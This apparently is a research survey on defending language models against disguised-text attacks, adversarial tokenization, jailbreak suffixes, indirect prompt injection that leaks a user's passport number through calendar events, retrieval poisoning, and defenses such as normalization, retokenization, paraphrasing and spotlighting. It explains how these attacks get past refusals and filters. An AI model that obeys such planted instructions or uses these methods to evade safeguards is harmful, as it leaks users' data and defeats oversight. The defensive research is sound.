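### Four ways to disguise text

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, divided attacks that leave the displayed text looking the same into four classes:

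- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with one that has the same or nearly the same shape, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a.
- Reorderings use control characters, intended for mixing languages like English and Arabic, to display text in a different order from the one in the file.
- Deletions use characters such as backspace, which hide a neighboring character from view but leave it in the file.

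NFKC undoes some look-alikes, such as full-width letters, but it does nothing about the other three classes.

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models as black boxes, using an evolutionary search to decide where to place up to five disguises in each text. One model judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks made it give the attacker's target label up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for unchanged text. An attacker who saw only the label the model output, not its probabilities, reached 79.6%.

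The effect of these attacks depended on the model's preprocessing. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of an IBM classifier for toxic comments by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues think the classifier's tokenizer probably ignores those characters, which would already be a form of canonicalization.

Chat models are also vulnerable. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, disguised ten requests that models should refuse and sent them to seven open models. Attacks using zero-width characters succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. Look-alike attacks succeeded in 42.1% to 58.7%, depending on the type of substitution, and those using letters from other alphabets succeeded most often. NFKC would convert the full-width and mathematical letters in that test to ordinary ones, but it would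 leave most letters from other alphabets unchanged.

Look-alikes succeeded 92% of the time on Mistral 7B but 10% on gpt-oss-20b. The test used only ten requests and some of the models are easy to jailbreak, so part of the success may have nothing to do with the disguises. Requests written in Base64, a code that uses ordinary letters and digits, succeeded 64.3% of the time, and no form of Unicode normalization decodes them.

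*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Deletions are harder to deliver, because most programs don't copy the deleted characters to the clipboard.

### Why each disguise needs its own step

A defender can restore an English word by deleting the invisible characters an attacker inserted, but has to replace look-alike letters with the originals. If an attacker writes "bank" with a Cyrillic а, deleting that letter leaves "bnk".

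Replacing look-alike letters requires a table of them. Unicode publishes lists of confusable characters, but these are separate from its normalization forms. The right replacement also depends on context, because a Cyrillic а is correct in a Russian word. A defender could replace letters only in words that mix alphabets, but an attacker can spell an English word such as "cope" entirely in Cyrillic letters. Boucher and colleagues consider look-alikes perhaps the hardest of the four classes to defend against, partly because Unicode is so large.

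Reorderings and deletions need yet another treatment. Suppose a document displays the account number 1234 but stores 4321 between control characters that reverse it. Stripping the control characters leaves 4321, the wrong number. Boucher and colleagues recommend applying Unicode's display rules first, so that the model reads the digits in the order a person sees. Similarly, when a backspace hides a letter, the defender has to remove both.

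The order of the steps matters as well. Suppose an attacker puts a zero-width space between an e and its separate accent. NFKC can't combine them across the gap. If the defender normalizes first and strips invisible characters afterward, the result is still an e and a separate accent, and a second run would turn them into é. NFKC and stripping are both strict canonicalizations on their own, but running them once in that order is not. A safer pipeline repeats them:

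```
text = apply backspaces and display-order rules
repeat:
    text = remove unwanted invisible characters
    text = replace look-alike letters
    text = NFKC(text)
until text stops changing
tokens = standard tokenizer(text)
```

The word "unwanted" matters because some writing systems and many emoji need invisible joiners.

Boucher and colleagues also tested a single defense against all four classes of attack. It renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so the model gets only what a person could see. They tested it with an English-to-French translator on 500 attacked sentences from each class. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions and most of those that used look-alikes, but it somewhat reduced translation quality. It failed on the remaining look-alikes because the OCR software misread them more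 often than ordinary letters.

That test was static because its attacks came from earlier experiments without OCR. An adaptive attacker could look for characters that the OCR software misreads in ways that help the attack.

### Hidden instructions in invisible characters

Invisible characters can also spell out a whole message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models follow instructions that a human reader can't see. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves wrote the instruction either in a binary code made of two zero-width characters or in Unicode Tags, a block of normally invisible characters that mirrors the basic alphabet.

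Graves gave some prompts no hint, mentioned in others that certain code points carried a hidden instruction, and explained the full decoding rules in a third set. In a fourth condition, the prompt included the rules and the hidden text also told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 replies from five models. The table shows how often a model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both codes and all four conditions.

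| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Tools help because the model can decode the characters with a short program instead of working them out itself. The highest rates also required hints. Models followed the hidden instruction 0% to 11% of the time with Python but no hint, and at most 1.1% of the time with neither. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't add decoding rules to the model's prompt, but an attacker who also controls the description of a tool the model uses might be able to.

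The models also responded to different codes. With Python and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages but almost none of the Tags messages. Claude Opus 4 followed every Tags message and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. A filter that removes only one code could therefore protect one company's model but leave another's exposed.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, got much higher rates without any decoding hint. Their tool lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment so that a chatbot's answer will contain a telltale phrase. The instruction, written in Tags, survived copying through email, Word, Google Docs and PDF. According to their ratings, which also draw on outside reports, several versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok followed it in all 12 trials.

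The difference in tasks may explain the gap. Adding a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with the assignment, while Graves's hidden instruction contradicted the visible question. Graves also counted a reply only if it gave the hidden answer and omitted the correct one. A low rate in *Reverse CAPTCHA* therefore doesn't mean a model will ignore every hidden instruction.

The GPT-5 models never produced the phrase, and Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI removes Tags before the text reaches the models. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text but warned the user about it instead of following it. The warning is useful, but it depends on the model detecting the attack every time.

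Stripping Unicode tag characters takes one line of code and completely removes any instruction hidden in them. Canonicalization works unusually well here because the message exists only in characters that rarely appear in ordinary text.

### How a tokenizer splits a word

Invisible characters also do damage by changing how the tokenizer divides the visible text. Boucher and colleagues note that an invisible character in the middle of a word can make a model process the word as several shorter ones. Retokenization produces similar splits without changing any characters.

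Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, the developer starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. This repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each joined pair becomes a merge rule, and the tokenizer applies the rules to new text in the order they were created.

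Suppose a tokenizer has learned these rules:

```
1. i + n      -> in
2. in + g     -> ing
3. s + t      -> st
4. u + d      -> ud
5. st + ud    -> stud
6. stud + y   -> study
7. study + ing -> studying
```

Normally, it turns "studying" into one token. In BPE-dropout, the tokenizer skips merges at random, with a probability set by the dropout rate. At a rate of 0 it gives the standard tokens, and at 1 it leaves only single characters or bytes. The same word can then come out in several ways:

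| Merges skipped | Tokens |
|---|---|
| None | studying |
| Rule 7 | study, ing |
| Rule 6 | stud, y, ing |
| Rules 2 and 5 | st, ud, y, in, g |
| All | s, t, u, d, y, i, n, g |

Skipping rule 6 also prevents rule 7, because the token "study" never forms. A text of n characters can be split in up to 2^(n−1) ways, since each gap between characters may or may not be a boundary. The true number is smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length.

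Models can read most of these splits, even though their training text used only the standard one. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with random splits, and up to 90.8% when the text was split into single characters.

### Random splits against an optimized suffix

An optimizer chooses a jailbreak suffix for the effect of its exact tokens. BPE-dropout replaces many of these tokens with smaller ones that the optimizer never tried, while the request remains readable. Jain and colleagues expected this to break the attack without changing the prompt as much as paraphrasing does.

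They tested a dropout rate of 0.4 on three open models and averaged the results over four random runs. The table also includes their attempt at an adaptive attack, which used a suffix of single characters separated by spaces because dropout can't split a single character.

| Model | Tokens | Request alone | Original suffix | Single-character suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Standard | 6% | 79% | 7% |
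| Vicuna | Dropout 0.4 | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | Standard | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| Guanaco | Dropout 0.4 | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Falcon | Standard | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| Falcon | Dropout 0.4 | 73% | 78% | 81% |

Dropout reduced the original attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On Falcon, the rate rose from 70% to 78%, but this is weak evidence about the defense because Falcon complied with 78% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. Jain and colleagues had optimized the suffix on the other two models, and it gave the attacker no advantage on Falcon.

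The single-character suffix did no better than the original against dropout on Vicuna and Guanaco, and only slightly better on Falcon. This was a weak test, because Jain and colleagues optimized the suffix without dropout, and on Vicuna it barely worked even with standard tokenization. An attack that averaged over many random splits, as EOT does for random image transformations, would test the defense better.

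Random splitting also made the models comply more often with harmful requests that had no suffix. At a splitting rate of 0.4, compliance rose slightly, from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. At higher rates, Guanaco complied about as often without the suffix as with it. Jain and colleagues suggested that the models had learned in training to refuse harmful requests in their standard tokens but not in split ones.

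### Splitting a request to avoid a refusal

Two years later, *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) turned that weakness into an attack. The attack leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged and alters only its tokens. For example, Llama 3 normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but an attacker can split it into "peng" and "uin" instead.

They first sampled random splits and found that models could still answer questions, with accuracy falling gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one. In a test with one harmful request, splits far from the standard also tended to produce more compliant answers. The full attack searches for a split v of the request that makes a cooperative opening r as likely as possible:

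maximize p(r | v), over all splits v of the same text

Checking every split would take too long, so the search starts with one split, tries small changes to its boundaries, keeps the best result and repeats.

Geh and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied with the request. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack's unusual token splits raised the average score from 0.023 to 0.275 on Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 on Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 on OLMo 2. An optimized suffix reached only 0.073 on Llama 3 but 0.170 on Gemma 2, slightly higher than the attack's score there.

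The same splits also helped harmful requests get past LlamaGuard, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. It missed 3.3% of the harmful requests in their standard tokens and 16.2% after the attack. Geh and colleagues chose the splits to influence Llama 3, not LlamaGuard, so a search aimed at both might get past the filter more often.

Their explanation is that models learn language from an enormous amount of text, which helps them interpret unusual splits, but learn to refuse from much less. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found evidence for this in OLMo 2. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe correctly classified every harmful prompt with standard tokens, but only 31.7%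 of them after the attack. A second probe, which identified the topic of the request, performed no worse under the attack than with random splits.

Random splits with the same number of extra tokens reduced the refusal probe's accuracy to 60.3%. Breaking up the text therefore caused more than half of the drop, even without a search for the most harmful boundaries. The probe measures a signal related to refusal, not refusal itself, but the result fits the increase in compliance that Jain and colleagues saw at high dropout rates.

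### Restoring the standard tokens

The canonical direction is toward the standard tokens. A defender can convert whatever tokens arrive back into text and run the normal tokenizer on it:

T(t) = encode(decode(t))

If t and t′ are two splits of the same text, they decode to the same string, so T(t′) = T(t). An attacker can therefore try every possible split and the model will still receive the same tokens. Few of the defenses for images or audio achieve this exact equality.

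Geh and colleagues caution that retokenization solves the problem completely only if tokens and strings correspond one to one, which they don't in most deployed models. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter q. Retokenizing discards the distinction between them, which could matter to a developer who chose one deliberately. This loss shouldn't reopen the attack, because the model still receives only the tokenizer's normal output.

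This defense matters for a hosted service that accepts lists of tokens from its users. A service that accepts only text already tokenizes it in the standard way, so users can't choose how the text is split. People who run an open model on their own computers can skip the step, but they can also retrain the model.

Restoring the standard tokens doesn't stop an optimized suffix that arrives as ordinary text, because the attacker can optimize it for those tokens. BPE-dropout weakens such a suffix by splitting words at random, but the nonstandard splits also make the model's refusals less reliable. On a text-only service, random splitting may therefore give users a way around refusals that they didn't have before. They can't choose the split, but they can get a new one each time they resend a request.

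A defender who wants random splitting can reduce this risk by training the model on it, as Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo 2 to respond to unusual splits as it had to standard ones, which cut the tokenization attack's success rate from 40% to between 2% and 4%. The training had to include harmful requests, since harmless ones alone left the rate at 31.5%. It also needed finely split text, since milder splitting left the rate at 16.5%. The training didn't protect against jailbreaks in general, and some versions made two of the three models tested more vulnerable to a suffix attack.

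The training did help with misspellings, which standard tokenization can't undo because the text itself has changed. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, the original OLMo 2 gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of them, up from none. Two versions trained on both harmful and harmless requests stayed at or below 1%, but one trained only on harmless requests reached 26.5%.

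## Does paraphrasing remove jailbreaks and prompt injections?

Paraphrasing removes most jailbreaks that depend on a string of odd tokens, but does little against malicious instructions written in ordinary language. In a Google DeepMind experiment on Gemini 2.0, attackers who adapted to a paraphraser succeeded 4.8% of the time with random tokens and 95.2% of the time with natural language. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text instead of rewriting it, also fails against most adaptive attacks.

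### How the rewrite works

The defender puts a second language model, the paraphraser, in front of the main one. Against jailbreaks, it rewrites the user's prompt. Against prompt injections, it rewrites the email, web page or other document that the system has retrieved, and leaves the user's request alone. The main model sees only the rewrite:

```
against jailbreaks:
    answer = model(paraphrase(prompt))

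against prompt injections:
    answer = model(request, paraphrase(document))
```

Jain and colleagues describe paraphrasing as the text version of an older image defense, in which a generative model encodes a picture and then rebuilds it. They hoped the paraphraser would preserve natural instructions but fail to copy an adversarial string accurately enough for the attack to work.

A paraphraser restates a text's meaning, so it usually drops a meaningless jailbreak suffix. Even one that copied the suffix would probably introduce errors. If it copied each of 20 tokens correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would reproduce the whole suffix about 1% of the time (0.8^20).

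Paraphrasing preserves a clear request because many different sentences can express it. For the same reason, it also preserves a clear malicious instruction that an attacker has added to an email.

### Optimized suffixes

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to paraphrase harmful requests that had an optimized suffix attached. The table shows how often three open models complied.

| Model | Request with suffix | Paraphrased request with suffix | Request alone |
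|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. For example, when ChatGPT paraphrased the request about breaking into a secure network, it left out the suffix, and Vicuna refused.

Paraphrasing could protect Alpaca only slightly, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Compliance fell to 88% with paraphrasing because ChatGPT's safety training sometimes made it refuse to paraphrase a harmful request and return an apology, which Alpaca then received as its prompt. Such refusals can act as an extra filter, which a defender loses by using a more compliant paraphraser.

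These results come from a static test, because Jain and colleagues had optimized the suffix without the paraphraser in place.

### Making the paraphraser repeat an attack

An attacker who knows the paraphraser can try to control what it writes. Jain and colleagues describe an attack in two stages. The attacker first finds a string s that jailbreaks the main model, then searches for an input u that makes the paraphraser output s:

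maximize p(s | u) = p(s₁ | u) · p(s₂ | u, s₁) · … · p(sₙ | u, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here p is the paraphraser's probability for each next token, and u includes the instruction to paraphrase. The input u doesn't have to resemble s, because the attacker only cares about the paraphraser's output.

To test the second stage, Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat as the paraphraser. They used the same kind of optimizer that produces jailbreak suffixes to find a gibberish input that made the paraphraser reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. An attacker who plans for the paraphraser can therefore get odd tokens through it.

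The test covered only the paraphraser's output, so it doesn't show how often the full attack would jailbreak the main model. It also required access to the paraphraser's parameters. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be much harder when the attacker knows neither the paraphraser nor its instructions. They left open whether an input optimized on one paraphraser would work on another.

Optimizers have improved since that test. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a 100% success rate on 40 undefended open models, using suffixes that average only 7.34 tokens. Their method regularly picks a new target answer from those the model is already fairly likely to give, instead of forcing the model toward a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is". A shorter suffix could make the two-stage attack easier, because the paraphraser has fewer tokens to reproduce.

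An attacker who can make the main model misbehave with ordinary sentences doesn't need to control the paraphraser's exact words at all.

### Paraphrasing and prompt injection in Gemini

The most informative test of paraphrasing against prompt injection is in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash functions for reading and updating calendar events. In the test, an attacker plants an instruction in a calendar event and shares the event with a user. The user, who mentioned their passport number earlier in the conversation, asks Gemini to summarize the invitation. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls the update function and writes the passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it.

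The attacker doesn't know the passport number or the rest of the conversation, so the same planted message has to work for many users. Shi and colleagues optimized messages on one set of invented conversations and tested them on 500 others.

They used three automated attacks:

- Beam Search starts with a plain demand for the data and appends random tokens. It keeps the tokens that make Gemini more likely to produce the function call the attacker wants.
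- Actor-Critic uses one language model to write messages and another to suggest improvements, guided by a score based on Gemini's output probabilities.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also uses a language model to write messages, but it needs only Gemini's output. It keeps the messages whose output is closest to the wanted function call, counted in character edits, and develops them further.

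TAP and Actor-Critic produce readable text, such as a notice that urgent server maintenance requires the assistant to send certain details. Beam Search produces a readable demand followed by gibberish that resembles a jailbreak suffix.

In the static test, Shi and colleagues optimized the messages against Gemini without a defense, then added the paraphraser. In the adaptive test, they optimized the messages with the paraphraser in place. The table gives the success rate of the best message from each attack.

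| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, static | Paraphrasing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing stopped most Beam Search attacks, as expected from the results for jailbreak suffixes. The paraphraser probably dropped the random tokens and left only the plain instruction, which Gemini was less likely to follow.

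TAP's messages did much better because the attack depends on their meaning. The static version still lost 23 points, possibly because some messages needed exact wording or formatting to get Gemini to produce a valid function call. When TAP was given Gemini's responses to the paraphrased messages, it found one that worked in about 476 of the 500 test conversations.

That result weakens the argument that a private paraphraser protects a company because attackers can't copy it. TAP didn't need the paraphraser's parameters or Gemini's output probabilities. It found its best message after 1,080 queries, compared with 4,320 without a defense. There is no sign that paraphrasing made the search longer, but the number of queries varies too much between runs to conclude that it made the attack easier.

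Shi and colleagues tested defenses in only one scenario, with one type of private data, to limit the computing required. They also attacked the model without the other safeguards that Google's products add to Gemini. The 95.2% figure therefore measures how well paraphrasing protects this model, not how often a real user would lose data.

### Why some adaptive attacks did worse

Beam Search and Actor-Critic both did worse after adapting to the paraphraser. An ideal adaptive attack would never do worse than a static one, because the attacker could always reuse the static message. These two attacks must therefore have failed to find the best messages available.

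Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the optimizers a noisy or uneven score to follow. They compare this to the hidden gradients that made early image defenses look strong. They did not test this explanation.

Their suspicion is plausible because of how Beam Search works. It adds random tokens and checks whether Gemini becomes more likely to make the call the attacker wants. If the paraphraser deletes those tokens, useful and useless tokens produce the same score. Any remaining difference may come from the paraphraser choosing slightly different words on each run, in which case Beam Search keeps tokens by chance.

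Actor-Critic's score caused problems even without a defense. It averages the probabilities of all tokens in the wanted function call, so it can be high even when one unlikely token prevents the call. It also penalizes harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. Paraphrasing adds more noise, because the critic comments on the original message while Gemini responds to a rewritten one.

A defender should therefore use the higher of the static and adaptive results for each attack: 17.6% for Beam Search, 53.0% for Actor-Critic and 95.2% for TAP. A better optimizer could raise any of these figures. The adaptive version did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and attack that Shi and colleagues tested.

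### Results from other versions of Gemini

Paraphrasing had looked far more effective in earlier tests. Shi and colleagues first tested it on Gemini 1.5 against static attacks that tried to get the model to email a passport number to the attacker.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash, no defense | 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing | 1.5 Pro, no defense | 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
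| Actor-Critic | 97.6% | 1% | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 40% | 87.8% | 36.4% |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing stopped nearly every Actor-Critic attack, even though these attacks are written in natural language. On Gemini 2.0, more than half of them still worked after paraphrasing, even in the static test. The two tests used different scenarios and messages, so the model isn't the only possible cause of the difference. But Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and such models may be more likely to obey an instruction even after the paraphraser has made it less forceful.

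When Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection, the success rate of random-token attacks also fell much more than that of natural-language attacks. In the calendar scenario, without paraphrasing, the success rate of Beam Search (random tokens) fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to 0% on Gemini 2.5, while that of TAP (natural language) fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Natural-language injections are therefore also hard to stop with training, which doesn't change the input.

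A warning protected Gemini 2.0 much better than paraphrasing did. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information, adaptive TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time. This defense targets the harm in the test, and it could also stop a user from deliberately sharing a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues warn that it may work less well when an attack involves several function calls. Still, the comparison suggests that how the model treated an instruction mattered more here than the instruction's exact wording.

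### Attacks that depend on the choice of words

Some attacks fall between meaningless tokens and plain instructions. Shi and colleagues started with a simple injection that worked in 4% of new conversations, then randomly removed vowels and changed the case of letters. After 100 queries, the best version worked in 32%. They did not test this attack against paraphrasing, but a paraphraser would probably restore normal spelling and remove much of that gain, though the original instruction would remain.

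Other attacks keep the text fluent but search for wording that a model misclassifies. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B used as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In their main attack, one language model explains why the classifier flagged a text, a second turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, and a third rewrites it. A fourth checks that the new version has roughly the same meaning. The cycle repeats up to eight times.

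On GPT-4o, this attack succeeded for 51.5% of spam text messages and 96.8% of hateful or offensive posts. An older method that adds typos, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases the text without such guidance succeeded at most about 1% of the time. Two texts with similar meanings can therefore get different labels, but an attacker usually has to search for the right wording.

Paraphrasing may help if only unusual wordings fool the classifier, because the paraphrase may not keep the wording the attacker found. But the attacker may instead have softened the tone or added an innocent-sounding detail, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve either change.

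A paraphraser doesn't turn all sentences with the same meaning into one standard sentence. It may produce different wording for the clean and attacked texts, so the classifier can still label them differently.

The study's similarity check was also imperfect. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama gave high similarity scores to some texts that kept only fragments of the original. Some successful attacks may therefore have changed the meaning enough to make the new label reasonable.

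### Back-translation

Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Like other paraphrasing, it should disrupt meaningless tokens and unusual wording, but a competent translator should preserve a planted instruction.

Shi and colleagues tested something close to the first half of this process. They translated TAP's English messages into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and gave the translations to Gemini 2.0 without translating them back. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the messages, especially the most successful ones. Some weaker messages succeeded more often after translation, most of all in Chinese.

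This pattern may be partly statistical. A message that scores very high has little room to improve and may have benefited from lucky wording, so almost any change is likely to lower its score, while a weak message has more room to rise. A defender who translates every document could therefore make some failed attacks succeed, even if the average success rate falls.

### Paraphrasing a search query

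Many systems search a large collection of documents before answering, so a planted instruction can work only if the search finds it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied whether paraphrasing the user's query can keep a poisoned document out of the results. In the Gemini test, by contrast, the defender paraphrased the document containing the attack.

The search systems in their study use an embedding model E, which converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The system compares a query q with a document d by their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction:

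sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

It then gives the language model the documents with the highest scores, in this case the top five.

In tests by Chang and colleagues, documents with ordinary malicious instructions never reached the top five search results, because other documents matched the queries better. Their attack adds a short prefix, typically ten tokens, to the malicious document to raise its similarity to a chosen query. The attacker draws many random prefixes, scores them with the embedding model, and makes the tokens in the best ones more likely in the next round. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its parameters or the other documents.

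Chang and colleagues tested a defense that replaced each query with a paraphrase from a small language model. They made five paraphrases of each query and measured how often the poisoned document still reached the top five. It did so more than 90% of the time in eight of 11 document collections, even though the attacker had optimized the prefix only for the original wording. The rate was lowest, at about 44%, in a collection of papers about COVID-19.

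The prefix often still works after paraphrasing because embedding models are designed to give paraphrases similar lists of numbers. A poisoned document close to "Can I open a bank account from home?" will probably also be close to "Is it possible to set up a bank account remotely?"

An adaptive attacker can optimize the prefix z for several paraphrases q₁, …, q_K at once, by moving the document closer to their average:

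maximize the cosine similarity between (E(q₁) + … + E(q_K)) / K and E(z + d)

Chang and colleagues optimized the prefixes on paraphrases, much as EOT attacks optimize over random image transformations, and then tested them on paraphrases they had not used for optimization. The adapted attack recovered in every collection and sometimes did better than the original attack had without the defense. On a large collection of web passages, the poisoned document reached the top five 69.8% of the time without paraphrasing, 67.9% with it, and 79.1% after the attacker adapted.

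A similar effect arose by accident when Chang and colleagues attacked email assistants, because the assistants often shortened the user's question before searching. In one example, a question about how many deal discrepancies occur each day became a search for "deal discrepancies report". In one GPT-4o test, copying the expected question into the poisoned email got the email into the top five search results only 56% of the time, while an optimized prefix did so every time.

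After reaching the top five, an attack succeeds only if the language model follows the planted instruction. In another test, the poisoned email always reached GPT-4o, but the attacker's code ran in only 4% of trials when a single agent handled the task. The rate was 72% when several agents shared the work, possibly because the agent that ran the code had no information about its source.

Paraphrasing the documents instead of the queries might remove the strange prefix, just as paraphrasing removed most of Beam Search's effect on Gemini. But Chang and colleagues did not test this, and a defender would have to rewrite every document before indexing it, including all 8.8 million in one of their collections.

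### Marking untrusted text instead of rewriting it

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the original wording but shows the model which text comes from an untrusted source. The defender puts special markers around or throughout a retrieved document and tells the model to treat marked text as information rather than instructions. One early version replaced each space in the document with a warning word.

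Shi and colleagues inserted a special token after every eight characters of the retrieved text. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's usual tokens, much as random retokenization does, and less by making the text's source clear. They expected it to be weaker in languages such as Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word, so the inserted tokens leave most words intact.

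The table shows the results in the same calendar scenario on Gemini 2.0.

| Attack | No defense | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Spotlighting did better than paraphrasing in all three static tests, but adaptive Beam Search recovered much more of its success against spotlighting than against paraphrasing. This is probably because spotlighting splits the attacker's odd tokens but still passes all of their characters to Gemini, so an attacker can optimize the string with the markers in place. A paraphraser may delete the string entirely.

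Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads untrusted messages and can take actions such as sending emails. Their static attack used one standard template. Their adaptive attack used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising injections based on the agent's responses, with a limit of 800 queries.

| Model | Static, no defense | Static, spotlighting | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, spotlighting |
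|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against spotlighting more than 95% of the time on three of the four models. With spotlighting, static attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Meta SecAlign, the lowest rate above zero. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained by its developers to resist prompt injection, and only 5% of static attacks worked on it without spotlighting, so spotlighting accounts for little of the apparent protection.

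GPT-5 Mini is the exception, with Spotlighting reducing the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe an attacker with a larger budget could raise that rate.

On the other three models, spotlighting barely changed the median number of queries the attacker made before the first success. It rose from 13 to 14 for Gemini and stayed at 14 for Llama and 37 for Meta SecAlign.

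Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, rather than openly telling the agent to ignore the user. For example, the step might be to notify a security coordinator before sharing a list of participants. An agent may accept that claim as information about how to do its task, even when it identifies the text as coming from an outside source. A paraphraser would preserve that claim, although Nasr and colleagues did not test paraphrasing.

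People also got past spotlighting, with 265 successful attacks in a competition organized by Nasr and colleagues. On the one task used for this comparison, the share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), but on Grok 4 it was lower (2.7% versus 10.9%). Participants differed in skill and effort, so the higher share on Gemini doesn't show that spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

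## Does it help to randomize, hide or combine transformations?

Randomizing, hiding or combining transformations can make an attack slower or harder to design, but none of these methods reliably stops attackers who plan for them. Random transformations lose much of their protection once the defender trains the model to handle them, and they give a persistent attacker a new chance on every try. Attackers can identify many hidden image transformations with 50 to a few hundred queries. Voting over noisy copies of an image gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes.

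### A barrage of random transformations

Random resizing failed because attackers could average over its possible draws (EOT). The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the draws far more varied. For each image, the defender picks transformations from a large pool that includes blurs, rotations, color changes, added noise and JPEG compression, then applies them one after another in random order, each at a random strength. Raff and colleagues reported that accuracy under attack was 24 times higher than with adversarial training.

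Some of these transformations have no usable gradient, so BaRT's designers tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the imitations were poor. Each network's output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network couldn't reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further.

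Sitawarin and colleagues re-implemented BaRT, because the original code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The classifier got 88% of clean images right. They then attacked it with changes of up to 16 steps per pixel. Accuracy fell to 52% when the attack relied mostly on differentiable imitations of the transformations, to 36% when it treated every transformation as the identity function, and to 25% when it used exact gradients wherever they exist and imitations elsewhere.

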